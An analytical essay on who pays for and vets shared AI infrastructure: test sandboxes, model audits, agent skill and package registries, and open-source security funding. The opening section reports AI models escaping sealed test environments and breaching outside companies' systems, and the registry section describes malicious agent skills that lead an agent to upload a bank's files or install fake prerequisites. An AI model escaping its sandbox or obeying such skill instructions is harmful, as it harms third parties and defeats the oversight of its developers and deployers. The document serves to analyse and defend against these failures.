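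*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) calls this one incident with four announcements. This is slightly overstated, because Google's incidents happened in May and Anthropic's go back to January. More accurately, one supplier's weakness affected different customers over several months. Two other well-known incidents from that summer had different causes. In one, OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, a test by AISI, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

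Sharing a supplier can be dangerous because one mistake can expose every company at once. Suppose four companies each build a test environment, and each has a one-in-ten chance of leaving the internet connected by mistake. There is a 34% chance that at least one company is exposed, but almost no chance that all four are. If they share one environment with the same one-in-ten chance of a mistake, there is a 10% chance that all four are exposed, and otherwise none are. The average number of exposed companies is 0.4 in both cases.

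Checking changes the comparison. Suppose each company inspects the environment it uses and has an even chance of noticing an open connection.

| Arrangement | Average number of companies exposed |
|---|---|
| Separate or shared environments, no inspection | 0.4 |
| Separate environments, each company inspects its own | 0.2 |
| Shared environment, companies keep their findings to themselves | 0.2 |
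| Shared environment, companies tell one another what they find | 0.025 |

The last figure is so low because all four companies would have to miss the fault. It is somewhat optimistic, since companies that use similar methods tend to miss the same things. Anthropic's first automated search, for example, missed the transcripts containing its fourth incident. Still, a shared environment is much safer than separate ones if its users inspect it and talk to one another.

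Inspecting a shared sandbox is close to a best-shot good, since one customer's discovery can lead to a repair for all of them. It also needn't take much effort. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and had identified three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it notified the affected developers in late July. The weakness had been there since at least January, and any of the four customers could have looked earlier.

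Strategic waiting probably doesn't explain this case, which looks like a failed volunteer's dilemma. A company that believes a sandbox is sealed doesn't weigh the cost of checking it against the chance that somebody else will. Sabin cites a source who said the AI companies and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, which left room for each side to rely on the other. A contract naming the person responsible for testing the connection might have helped more than an offer to share the cost of inspections, which wouldn't have done much if nobody thought an inspection was necessary.

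A firm that learns of an incident must also decide whether to tell others. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google learned of its incidents in late July but judged that it didn't need to disclose them publicly. Irregular had already informed the developers concerned, so Google's silence didn't leave them exposed. But a firm choosing a test supplier in August would have wanted to know that a fourth customer had been affected.

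Anthropic has since published precautions that any tester can copy. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to cut off the internet by default, verify this before every evaluation, and monitor each run as it happens. It also asks them to have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision before the real test begins. In-house testing can also go wrong. Anthropic found various misconfigurations in its own sandboxes, although none led to a breach of outside systems.

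Bengio and colleagues observe in the Singapore Consensus that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. The Irregular incidents fit this description, partly because they harmed organisations that had no part in the tests. Careful checking was therefore what was missing in 2026, and a trade association with money for sandboxes would do better to fund inspections and safe default settings than another sandbox.

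### Audits of models and audits of deployers' systems

Suppose 40 banks build agents on the same model. An audit of the model would help all 40, but an audit of one bank's payment agent mostly helps that bank, which has its own reason to pay for it. For agent audits, banks can usefully share methods, such as a common set of tests that each runs on its own agent.

Whether any single bank would gain more than the whole cost of auditing a shared model depends on how much access the auditor needs. Anybody who can use a model can pay for tests of how it behaves. If one bank would gain more than such a test costs and the auditor published the results, the 40 banks would be in a volunteer's dilemma. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the most common assessments, which are based on public information and products, can't provide enough assurance. An outsider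 often can't tell under what conditions a developer ran its own tests, or whether it left out unfavourable results.

Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing" as a remedy. Independent experts would use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to compare their systems and practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft and makes decisions about safety. The paper defines four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models. Level 2, a near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more access and relies less on what the company says. Levels 3 and 4 are not feasible yet. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

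The paper identifies four gaps: weak quality standards, too few auditors, weak incentives to commission audits, and a lack of technical methods for the two highest levels. Its eight proposed steps include accrediting auditors, creating a body to audit them, and protecting those who act in good faith from legal action. Many of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from a larger market for audits. This is a reason for some caution about how large they say the shortage is, but they are also best placed to know what developers haven't let them see.

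Upkeep is a bigger problem for audits than for sandboxes. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. Suppose an outside test of a model costs $400,000, and a bank would gain $500,000 from a year of reliable results. The bank would pay for the test if no one else did. If the developer updated the model every three months and each version needed a new test, the yearly cost would be $1.6 million. No bank would pay that alone. At least four would have to pool their money, which would turn the volunteer's dilemma into a threshold game. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining occasional deep audits with automated monitoring, which could lower the cost.

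### What developers let auditors see

Developers opened up considerably in 2026, and METR was involved in all four of the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot study of four developers, February to March | Each developer's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning | METR stated where redacted information mattered to its conclusions |
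| METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The final model, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning | OpenAI had to review and approve the text |
| METR's team at Anthropic, from October | Employee-like access to internal tools | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, November | Access within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

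The pilot came closest to shared infrastructure. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise, so a deployer could read about the risks from agents inside all four companies in one report. The June evaluation was more restricted. METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

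In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six people and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. A separate agreement lets METR investigate the four test-environment incidents for an initial eight weeks, during which Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

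*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is hard to answer, since Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably ask it to leave. But a deployer needs accurate information about a model more than it needs an auditor with the power to stop the developer, so the limits on what METR can publish matter more to deployers than its lack of authority.

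### Who pays and who gets to read the results

Brundage and colleagues worry that an auditor paid by the company it audits may hesitate to criticise it. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships and researchers to explore other ways of paying for audits. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Governments also pay for some testing, through bodies such as AISI. Brundage and colleagues would like AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund checks on the quality of audits, and philanthropists, governments and leading developers to fund research on better methods. Deployers are on neither list, though they would be among the main beneficiaries.

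The paper proposes that the audited company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report, while outsiders get a summary or redacted version. A deployer such as a bank would normally count as an outsider. Anthropic withholds some information because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. That is fair, but the bank then has to trust the auditor's conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

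*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what a public report can leave out. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. METR also read a confidential version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference hardly matters to a bank's payment agent. But the public wording, though accurate, left readers with a different impression, and they learned this only because an outsider had seen both versions.

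### Whether developers' own interest is enough

The case for leaving audits to the developers is stronger than it was at the start of 2026. A developer that wants to sell to banks benefits when an outsider vouches for its model, and it can give that outsider access that no bank could buy. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly says that outside assessments help validate the company's safety claims and build trust. Anthropic and OpenAI both allowed embedded assessors within a year of that statement. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

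However, a developer's interest in being trusted differs somewhat from a deployer's interest in knowing what is wrong. The two coincide when an audit goes well, but when it goes badly, the developer has a reason to delay publication or narrow the scope, and current agreements leave it some room to do so. Anthropic also concedes that its auditing before release gave no warning of the severity of the problems it later found in its test records, so auditors need better methods as well as better access.

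On balance, the evidence suggests a shortage of deep audits with results that deployers can read, and little sign of duplication. The same few evaluators work with several developers, which makes models easier to compare. It also creates a risk like the one at Irregular, because a weakness in METR's methods could leave the same problem undetected at every company it examines.

Deployers can't supply a deep audit themselves, so supplying one isn't a volunteer's dilemma for them. The developer resembles Olson's large member, except that it also decides what everyone else receives. The deployers' own dilemma is over who asks. A very large customer could make a published audit a condition of its contract, and every smaller customer would benefit. The bank that insisted would face a slower negotiation or a worse price, so each bank would rather another did it. Brundage and colleagues recommend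 that governments set such a condition when they buy AI systems, which would spare the banks from waiting for one another. A confidential copy would better protect the bank that negotiated it but wouldn't help the other 39.

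## Who vets and pays for registries of agent tools and packages

Anyone can download and inspect what a public registry lists, whereas a deployer needs the developer's permission for a deep audit of a model. A firm that finds a malicious package in a registry can get it removed for everybody. Paying people to keep checking the entries is harder, because new ones arrive every day and old ones change.

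### How an agent comes to depend on a registry

An agent can install packages, tool servers and skills. Packages are bundles of reusable code. Tool servers connect the agent to outside services such as a currency converter, and many follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Skills are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts attached.

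Suppose the bank's agent has to summarise a spreadsheet. It searches a skill marketplace, copies a folder whose description fits, reads the instructions and follows them. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill of this kind whose last step is to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly to validate it. The skill needs no malicious code, because the agent carries out this step with its own access to the bank's files and passwords.

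The bank gets little warning about what a skill can do. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and found signs that half could run commands directly on the user's computer. Only about one in eight declared any permissions, and 59% of those understated what they could do. The declaration lists tools that the agent may use without asking the user first, but it doesn't restrict the skill.

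One installation can also involve several registries. An entry in the official MCP Registry describes the software and points to it. The software may be a package on npm (the main registry for JavaScript) or PyPI (the main one for Python), and that package may need others.

### What vetting involves and what it costs

| Step | What it establishes | Continuing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of publisher | Who controls the account or web domain behind an entry | Account recovery and ownership disputes |
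| Signed build | Which build system produced a release | Small |
| Scanning | Whether an entry resembles known attacks | Computing for each new version, and new rules as attacks change |
| Human review | Whether a suspicious entry really is malicious | Staff time for each warning |
| Removal | Nothing new, but it stops further downloads | Staff on call, and appeals |

The first two steps cost little to maintain, but they show where a release came from, not whether it is safe. In March 2026 an attacker took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, and published two malicious versions. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested a rule meant to catch such attacks by refusing any release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one had. The rule can work only if an earlier release carried such evidence, which was true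 of only 17.5% of the attacked npm packages in the study. It flagged 17 malicious releases in reconstructed attacks, but the attackers could have got 15 of them through by adding evidence. The rule also blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

Most of the yearly cost is in the other three steps. Michael Winser is a co-founder of Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security. Slashdot's *Open Source Registries Don't Have Enough Money To Implement Basic Security* reports his estimate that a registry the size of crates.io, which serves the Rust programming language, could cost $5 million to $8 million a year to run, even without substantial spending on bandwidth and infrastructure. Crates.io handles about 125 billion downloads a year, so this comes to $40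 to $64 per million downloads. Most users' shares would be tiny, but few users could justify paying the whole bill.

### Who runs the registries

| Registry | Who runs it | Who pays or donates services | Checks before listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Python Software Foundation | Cloud companies, grant-makers, sponsors and paying organisations | Light |
| npm | GitHub | GitHub | Light |
| MCP Registry | A working group of four people | Backers include Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP | Proof of publisher |
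| ClawHub (skills) | The OpenClaw project | NVIDIA, Tencent and VirusTotal supply scanners | Automated scans |
| AgentHub (agents) | University researchers, as a prototype | No permanent funder yet | Automatic validation of each agent's description |

Anyone can upload to PyPI, and its staff deal with most malware after publication. *CHASE* (2026) cites a package that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The package stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024, and had 37,100 downloads by then.

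Malicious packages are still a small share of the total. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a scan of 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days that found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, or one in a thousand. The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers set their scanner to raise very few false alarms. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports 219 malicious packages found in three months, against 8,249 new ones. This implies a rate of 2.7%, which looks too high because the study probably counted only some of the new packages. PyPI added 130,000 packages in 2025, about four times the study's pace, according to OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026).

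PyPI removed all 219, but the same researchers found more than 4,500 malicious packages on mirrors, which are copies of the registry that other organisations run. Removing a package from PyPI protects a deployer that installs from a mirror only if the mirror removes it too.

PyPI has more support for its servers than for its staffing. PyPI (2026) reported in August that AWS donates nearly all the cloud computing it uses and that Fastly's network answers almost 99% of requests. One and a half full-time employees handle new features, security reports and maintenance, and one more answers support requests. A grant from Alpha-Omega pays for a security engineer, and PyPI credits that post with getting malware removed in hours. PyPI's operator used 69% more AWS services in July 2026 than a year earlier, partly because agents and automated builds install so many packages.

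npm has a single corporate owner, GitHub, and publishes new packages instantly. Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025), in *AgentHub*, contrast this with Apple's App Store and CRAN, a registry for the statistical language R, where people review submissions first. Across the package registries, operators identified more than 845,000 malicious packages between 2019 and early 2025, with a median time to removal of about 39 hours, according to Alpha-Omega's *The Economics of Package Registries and Why It Matters*. Without a matching count of all packages, this says little about the rate on npm.

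### Tool servers

A publisher has to prove control of a GitHub account or web domain to list a tool server in the official MCP Registry. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the maintainers leave security scanning to the package registries that hold the code and the marketplaces that copy the entries. Users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation", according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*. The maintainers remove malware and spam when they learn of it, but they don't remove servers for having security vulnerabilities.

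This arrangement lets everyone assume that somebody else is checking, as AI companies and their supplier may have done with test environments in 2026. npm checks little before a package is published. ClawHub's *mcp-registry*, a security report on a skill that searches for tool servers, rates the skill itself as apparently safe but leaves users to vet any server the skill finds.

The registry's well-known backers don't guarantee it much labour, either. Its April 2026 charter lists four working-group members, all from smaller organisations, while the representatives of Anthropic and GitHub have moved to emeritus status. Automated monitoring was due by mid-year, but nobody had yet taken charge of it. The system for verifying publishers also needs upkeep. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* describes a 2026 bug that let some entries through without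 an ownership check when an outside registry was limiting requests.

Studies of tool servers have measured security weaknesses more than malicious behavior. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports that attackers could have hijacked 111 servers on mcp.so, an independent catalogue, through their maintainers' accounts and 98 through redirected links. On Pulse MCP, another catalogue, they could have hijacked only one server by each method.

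### Skill marketplaces

Skills have attracted the most research, but estimates of how many are malicious vary widely. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran suspicious skills in isolated environments and then reviewed them by hand. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, publishes ClawHub's automated verdicts and cites an earlier audit by the security firm Koi.

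| Study | Marketplaces | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | SkillsMP and skills.rest | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Koi's first audit | ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 | 12% |
| Koc and colleagues, May 2026 | ClawHub | 206 of 67,453 | 0.3% |
| Pandey and colleagues, July to August 2026 | ClawHub and SkillsMP | 206 of 6,309 | 3.3% |

Koi's audit uncovered a campaign in which attackers had uploaded hundreds of malicious skills, so the rate it found isn't typical. Pandey and colleagues relied on scores from an AI model, and about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were hacking tools that may have legitimate uses. Duplicates also inflate the totals. *MalSkillBench* (2026) includes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 86% of which told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. After removing duplicates, Yang and colleagues had 193 skills left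 and could confirm malicious intent in 148. They also confirmed only 95 of the 157 found by Liu and colleagues. A reasonable guess is therefore that 0.1% to 0.3% of skills are malicious outside a major attack, though the rate could be higher if some malicious skills evade every scanner.

The marketplaces' own warnings are far more common. In March 2026 they covered 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory, according to *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026). When the researchers compared 2,887 flagged cases with the software projects they came from, only 15 still looked suspicious. Most of the warnings were probably false alarms. An attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

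False alarms add many hours of human review. Yang and colleagues found that the best scanner used by any marketplace they tested missed 4.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 skills, 30 of them malicious. At those rates, the scanner would catch about 28 of the 30 and also flag 1,775 harmless skills. At ten minutes per flagged skill, a person would need about 300 hours to review them. *Technical Report* (2026), which documents 76 malicious skills confirmed by hand on ClawHub, reports that its researchers didn't have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. A free community scanner, skill-vetter, would cut the false alarms to about 630 while missing slightly more malicious skills, but none of the marketplaces that Yang and colleagues surveyed uses it. Two of them, SkillsMP and skills.rest, had no scanner, although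 Pandey and colleagues note that SkillsMP's documentation describes automated scans at installation.

ClawHub leaves the final decision to another AI model, which is much cheaper than human review. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because both may miss the same problems. They expect human checking to become the scarce resource as AI makes everything else cheaper to produce.

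A skill that passes vetting can still become dangerous later. Of the 2,871 skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample that relied on outside software, 99% didn't specify which version of at least one package to use, so an agent could install a newer release that nobody had checked with the skill. Holzbauer and colleagues found that an attacker could take over seven abandoned code repositories, which would affect 121 listed skills.

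The AgentHub prototype is designed to handle such changes by tying evidence about an agent to a specific version and keeping a permanent log of when publishers update, retire or withdraw the agent. Searches take that status into account by default. This would make outdated approvals easier to spot, but somebody would still have to produce the evidence for each new version.

### The registries' appeal for money

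In September 2025, eight organisations, including the operators of PyPI, crates.io and Maven Central, published a joint statement on who pays their costs, reproduced in Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025). GitHub, which pays for npm, didn't sign. The signatories objected that a few donors and companies fund services that handle billions, perhaps trillions, of downloads a month, while most commercial users contribute nothing. They suggested partnerships that reflect how much a company uses a registry, paid tiers for heavy users, and extra services such as usage statistics. The statement doesn't give total costs or donations, so the size of the shortfall is hard to judge.

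The signatories wrote that this was not yet a crisis. In May 2026, a larger group published a sequel, which forecast more than 10 trillion downloads for the year and put the registries' costs at millions of dollars annually. It also announced a working group under the Linux Foundation. According to the Rust Foundation (2026), the working group will develop funding models and help registries share information about attacks.

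The appeal has brought in some money, but so far it has produced more organisation than dependable income. Packagist, the registry for PHP, started a sponsorship programme, and Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, announced in *Walking the Walk on Package Registry Sustainability* that it was one of the first sponsors. Sonatype explained that donors can supply servers and bandwidth, but registries still have to pay the people who investigate malware and recover accounts. PyPI is asking companies about service agreements and considering limits on its heaviest users. According to Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs*, grants also support 26 security engineers in 11 open-source communities, on six-month terms that the funder has renewed once.

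### Are deployers in a volunteer's dilemma?

One supplier is enough to deal with a single malicious entry, but checking a whole registry is closer to a sum good, where each supplier's contribution adds to the total. Koc and colleagues found that 82% of the flagged skills on ClawHub had been flagged by only one of three scanners. Some of those flags were surely false positives, but the scanners also look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub judged malicious, while NVIDIA's scanner, which looks for risky instructions and permissions, flagged 7%. Adding a different scanner therefore helps much more than running a second copy of the first.

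Some companies do gain enough to run a whole registry. Sonatype sells products that depend on Maven Central and other registries, and GitHub's business is hosting software projects. They resemble Olson's large member, and deployers can free ride on them. A bank is less likely to pay $5 million a year, partly because it has a cheaper alternative. In a second trial, *One Detector Fits All* followed the 1,596 packages in use at a large software company. Even with a very sensitive scanner, the company's security team had only 1.24 false alarms a day to deal with. A large bank could protect itself this way with a few minutes' work a day, and would then gain little more from having the rest of PyPI vetted.

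Smaller parts of the work fit the volunteer's dilemma better. In 2023, AWS volunteered $144,000 to create PyPI's security engineer post, a sum that many large users could have justified alone. But the post needs a salary every year, and Alpha-Omega has since taken over the funding. Alpha-Omega's backers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and one bank, Citi.

Some vetting can be restricted to customers. PyPI has promised that ordinary installation will stay free, but a vendor can tie a checked catalogue to its own products or charge for it. Docker (2025) links each tool server it builds for its catalogue to an exact version of the source code and has added audits and trust levels for publishers. GitHub runs its own registry, which features servers from partner companies. A catalogue that only customers can use is a club good, and its vendor has a steady reason to maintain it. The vendor can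 also close it. Google Cloud's *Cloud API Registry release notes* announced that customers would lose access to tool servers through that registry on 30 July 2026.

### What small deployers are left with

A small firm without a security team still benefits when PyPI or npm removes malware. It can protect itself further, with almost no effort, by waiting before it installs new releases. Santos-Grueiro found that a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases in 12 past attacks that used stolen passwords or publishing credentials. Waiting two or three days would be safer, since the median time to removal across registries is 39 hours, but it would also delay urgent security fixes. Waiting is a form of free riding because it relies on somebody else to install or scan the release first. It would work less well if everyone relied on other users to discover the problem.

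Skills are harder for a small firm to handle. It can't investigate every warning when a marketplace flags nearly half its entries, and it can't rely on popularity either, since Pandey and colleagues found no consistent link between a skill's popularity and its safety. The practical answer is to limit the agent to a short list of skills at fixed versions. If 500 skills covered most of what a small bank needs, a scanner with a 17.8% false-alarm rate would flag about 90 of them, and one person could review those in two days. The list would need further checks whenever a skill changed, but 40 small banks could use it as easily as one. Any one of these banks has the resources to produce the list, but each would prefer that another bank do the work.

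## Who has paid for open-source security, and when

Companies faced a version of this choice long before they had AI agents to protect. Much of the software they run is open source, which means anyone may read, copy and change its code. When a maintainer fixes a flaw in a popular program, every user can install the fix, and most have paid nothing towards it. Open-source security is the closest comparison available for a shared AI facility. Companies have been paying for it, on and off, for more than a decade.

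The comparison has limits, because open-source programs usually exist before anyone asks a company for money. Somebody wrote them for an employer or for fun, and few people would run a registry's malware desk for fun. Unpaid work can also hide a shortage for years, whereas a testing centre without funding doesn't open. An open-source licence lets everybody use the code, but an auditor or registry operator can often turn away those who don't pay. A shared facility for deployers may therefore be harder to start than an open-source project, but easier to keep going if it can charge.

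### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an encryption library that many websites and devices use to keep passwords and payments private. On 7 April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read parts of a server's memory. News reports soon pointed out that OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations.

Its total income was larger. Steve Marquess, who handled the project's money, wrote in an essay reproduced by Zeus News that its foundation also sold support contracts and consulting at $250 an hour, but had never grossed more than $1 million in a year. Customers paid for particular things, such as a new feature or a government certification. They almost never paid for reviewing code or managing releases. Only one developer, Stephen Henson, had no other full-time job, and Marquess thought the project needed at least six people working full time.

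So companies paid for what they wanted for themselves and left the shared upkeep to others, much as the theory predicts. But OpenSSL was short of people as well as money. Marquess had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was free to work on. Some clients had asked whether paying more would help, but it wouldn't have, at least not quickly, because so few people were qualified.

In one week after Heartbleed, about 200 people gave roughly $9,000, mostly in gifts of $5 or $10. The companies followed on 24 April. The Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry’s collective response* (2014) named 12 corporate backers, including AWS, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The foundation's director, Jim Zemlin, had asked each company for $100,000 a year for three years, according to eWeek, and said every company he called wanted to help.

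Five more companies joined in May, and pledges totaled $5.4 million at the end of that month, according to InternetNews' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014). Silicon UK's *Linux Foundation’s CII Continues To Fund Open-Source Security Efforts* (2015) reported a total of about $5.5 million the following February. Companies therefore made nearly all of the first ten months' pledges within eight weeks of the disclosure.

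The Linux Foundation (2014) announced that the initiative had agreed to fund two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code, and to support OpenSSH and the Network Time Protocol, which synchronizes computers' clocks. Silicon UK's *Linux Foundation Invests $452,000 in Open Source Security Projects* reported a later round of grants to three projects.

The founders had wanted to end the practice of raising money only after a crisis. Three years on, the initiative had more work than it could pay for. Linux Magazine's *The Core Infrastructure Initiative Revisited* reported that the initiative had listed more than 170 projects that might be at risk. Dividing the $5.5 million equally among them over three years would have given each about $11,000 a year. The initiative had funded the Network Time Protocol project and a hostile offshoot, and it renewed neither grant for 2017. According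 to the magazine, the rivalry may have been the reason, so the lapsed grants aren't clear evidence that the money had run out.

### Log4Shell and the $150 million plan

In 2020 the Linux Foundation set up the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which took over the initiative's work. Members pay dues, which OpenSSF now lists as $250,000 for the top tier, Premier, or $270,000 for a company new to the Linux Foundation. In October 2021 OpenSSF announced $10 million in new commitments.

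Log4Shell followed two months later. It was a flaw in Log4j, a free Java library that programs use to record what they do. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a short line of text. Log4j was inside thousands of commercial products, and a small group of volunteers maintained it. The White House called technology companies to a meeting in January 2022, and in May the OpenSSF presented a ten-point plan at a second summit in Washington.

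The plan would cost about $150 million over two years. OpenSSF's *10-Point Open Source and Software Supply Chain Security Mobilization Plan Released* reported that Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware had together pledged just over $30 million, a fifth of the total. The OpenSSF expected to find more funding as the plan developed. It is unclear how much of the $30 million the six companies eventually paid.

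Grants are only part of what companies spend. In an informal poll mentioned in the same announcement, OpenSSF members put their existing spending on open-source security at more than $110 million. Nobody audited that figure, and companies may have counted generously. But much of the work is employees repairing code that their own employer uses, and the grant totals include none of it.

### Alpha-Omega's grants

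Alpha-Omega, which now pays for PyPI's security engineer, provides the best record of money spent rather than promised. Microsoft and Google started it in February 2022 with $5 million. Scovetta and Winser (2022) announced in *Alpha-Omega Project First Year In Review, Plus New Funding Pledge* that AWS would add $2.5 million.

Alpha-Omega's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) lists $2.84 million in grants for the year and $4.9 million since the project began, which implies about $2.1 million in 2022. The largest recipients in 2023 were the Linux kernel ($620,000), the Eclipse Foundation ($600,000) and Prossimo, which rewrites critical software in safer programming languages ($530,000). OpenSSL received $127,968. Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts the 2024 total at $4.55 million, of which 63% paid for security staff at open-source organisations.

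OpenSSF put Alpha-Omega's 2024 grants at nearly $6 million. That year Alpha-Omega began counting grants in the year recipients used them rather than the year of payment, which may explain why its three-year total of "nearly $8.6 million" is less than the sum of its yearly figures. By March 2026 the total had passed $20 million, so Alpha-Omega issued more in about 15 months than in its first three years, though accounting may explain part of the increase.

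### The xz backdoor

In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz, a compression tool included in almost every version of Linux. Somebody had hidden a backdoor in it that would have let an attacker into servers around the world. The backdoor had reached a few test versions of Linux but hardly any of the systems that companies rely on.

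Lasse Collin had maintained xz for years as an unpaid hobby. In 2022 he told users who complained about slow progress that his mental health had limited what he could do. Several accounts, which may all have belonged to the attacker, pressed him to accept help. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan provided useful help for about two years, gained the right to publish releases, and then inserted the backdoor.

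Any large company that used Linux could easily have afforded to pay Collin a salary. The only party that volunteered to help wanted to break into the computers of the software's users. In the volunteer's dilemma, it doesn't matter who volunteers, but whoever maintains software can also tamper with it. A registry that accepted free vetting from anyone who offered would run the same risk.

A salary might not have prevented the xz attack. Companies may not have known they depended on xz, and a tired maintainer may want a trusted colleague more than money. After scanning more than 9,000 projects, Alpha-Omega concluded that many maintainers of smaller projects already worked nights and weekends and that "adding money isn't a quick fix."

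### Twelve and a half million dollars from AI companies

On 17 March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. These seven funders belong to five corporate groups, since Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind. Google described them that way in a statement quoted in Neowin's *Google announces multi-million-dollar investment in open-source security*. Alpha-Omega and the OpenSSF manage the money.

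It came after AI models had become good at finding flaws and maintainers couldn't keep up with the reports, rather than after a single disaster. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) traces the change. In January the founder of curl, a tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports because AI had produced so many worthless ones. By the summer the reports were often right, which was in some ways worse because somebody had to act on them. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70.

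Several of the funders build the models that find these flaws, so their money may be more a contribution to fixing a problem their products worsen than a gift. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains much of the Linux kernel, said in the announcement that grants alone wouldn't solve the problem AI tools were causing, although he expected the OpenSSF's staff to help.

| When | Fund or plan | Who pledged | Amount pledged | Known spending |
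|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | Core Infrastructure Initiative | 17 companies | $5.5 million over three years | $452,000 in one round, among other grants |
| October 2021 | OpenSSF | Member companies | $10 million | Unclear |
| May 2022 | Ten-point plan, priced at $150 million | Six companies | Over $30 million | Unclear |
| 2022–24 | Alpha-Omega | Microsoft, Google and AWS | $7.5 million by the end of 2022 | Roughly $9 million |
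| March 2026 | Grants through Alpha-Omega and the OpenSSF | Five corporate groups | $12.5 million | Too early to tell |

These rows shouldn't be added together, because some companies may have counted the same money towards more than one of them.

### Five coalitions in one summer

Between May and July 2026, companies announced five joint projects to deal with the flood of reports.

| Coalition | Led by | Main work | Money announced | Who gets the result |
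|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Tests and repairs packages that companies run | $5 billion | Subscribers, with fixes also going back to the original projects |
| Athena | Chainguard | Gathers members' findings in confidence and repairs them | No sum | Members first, for 30 days |
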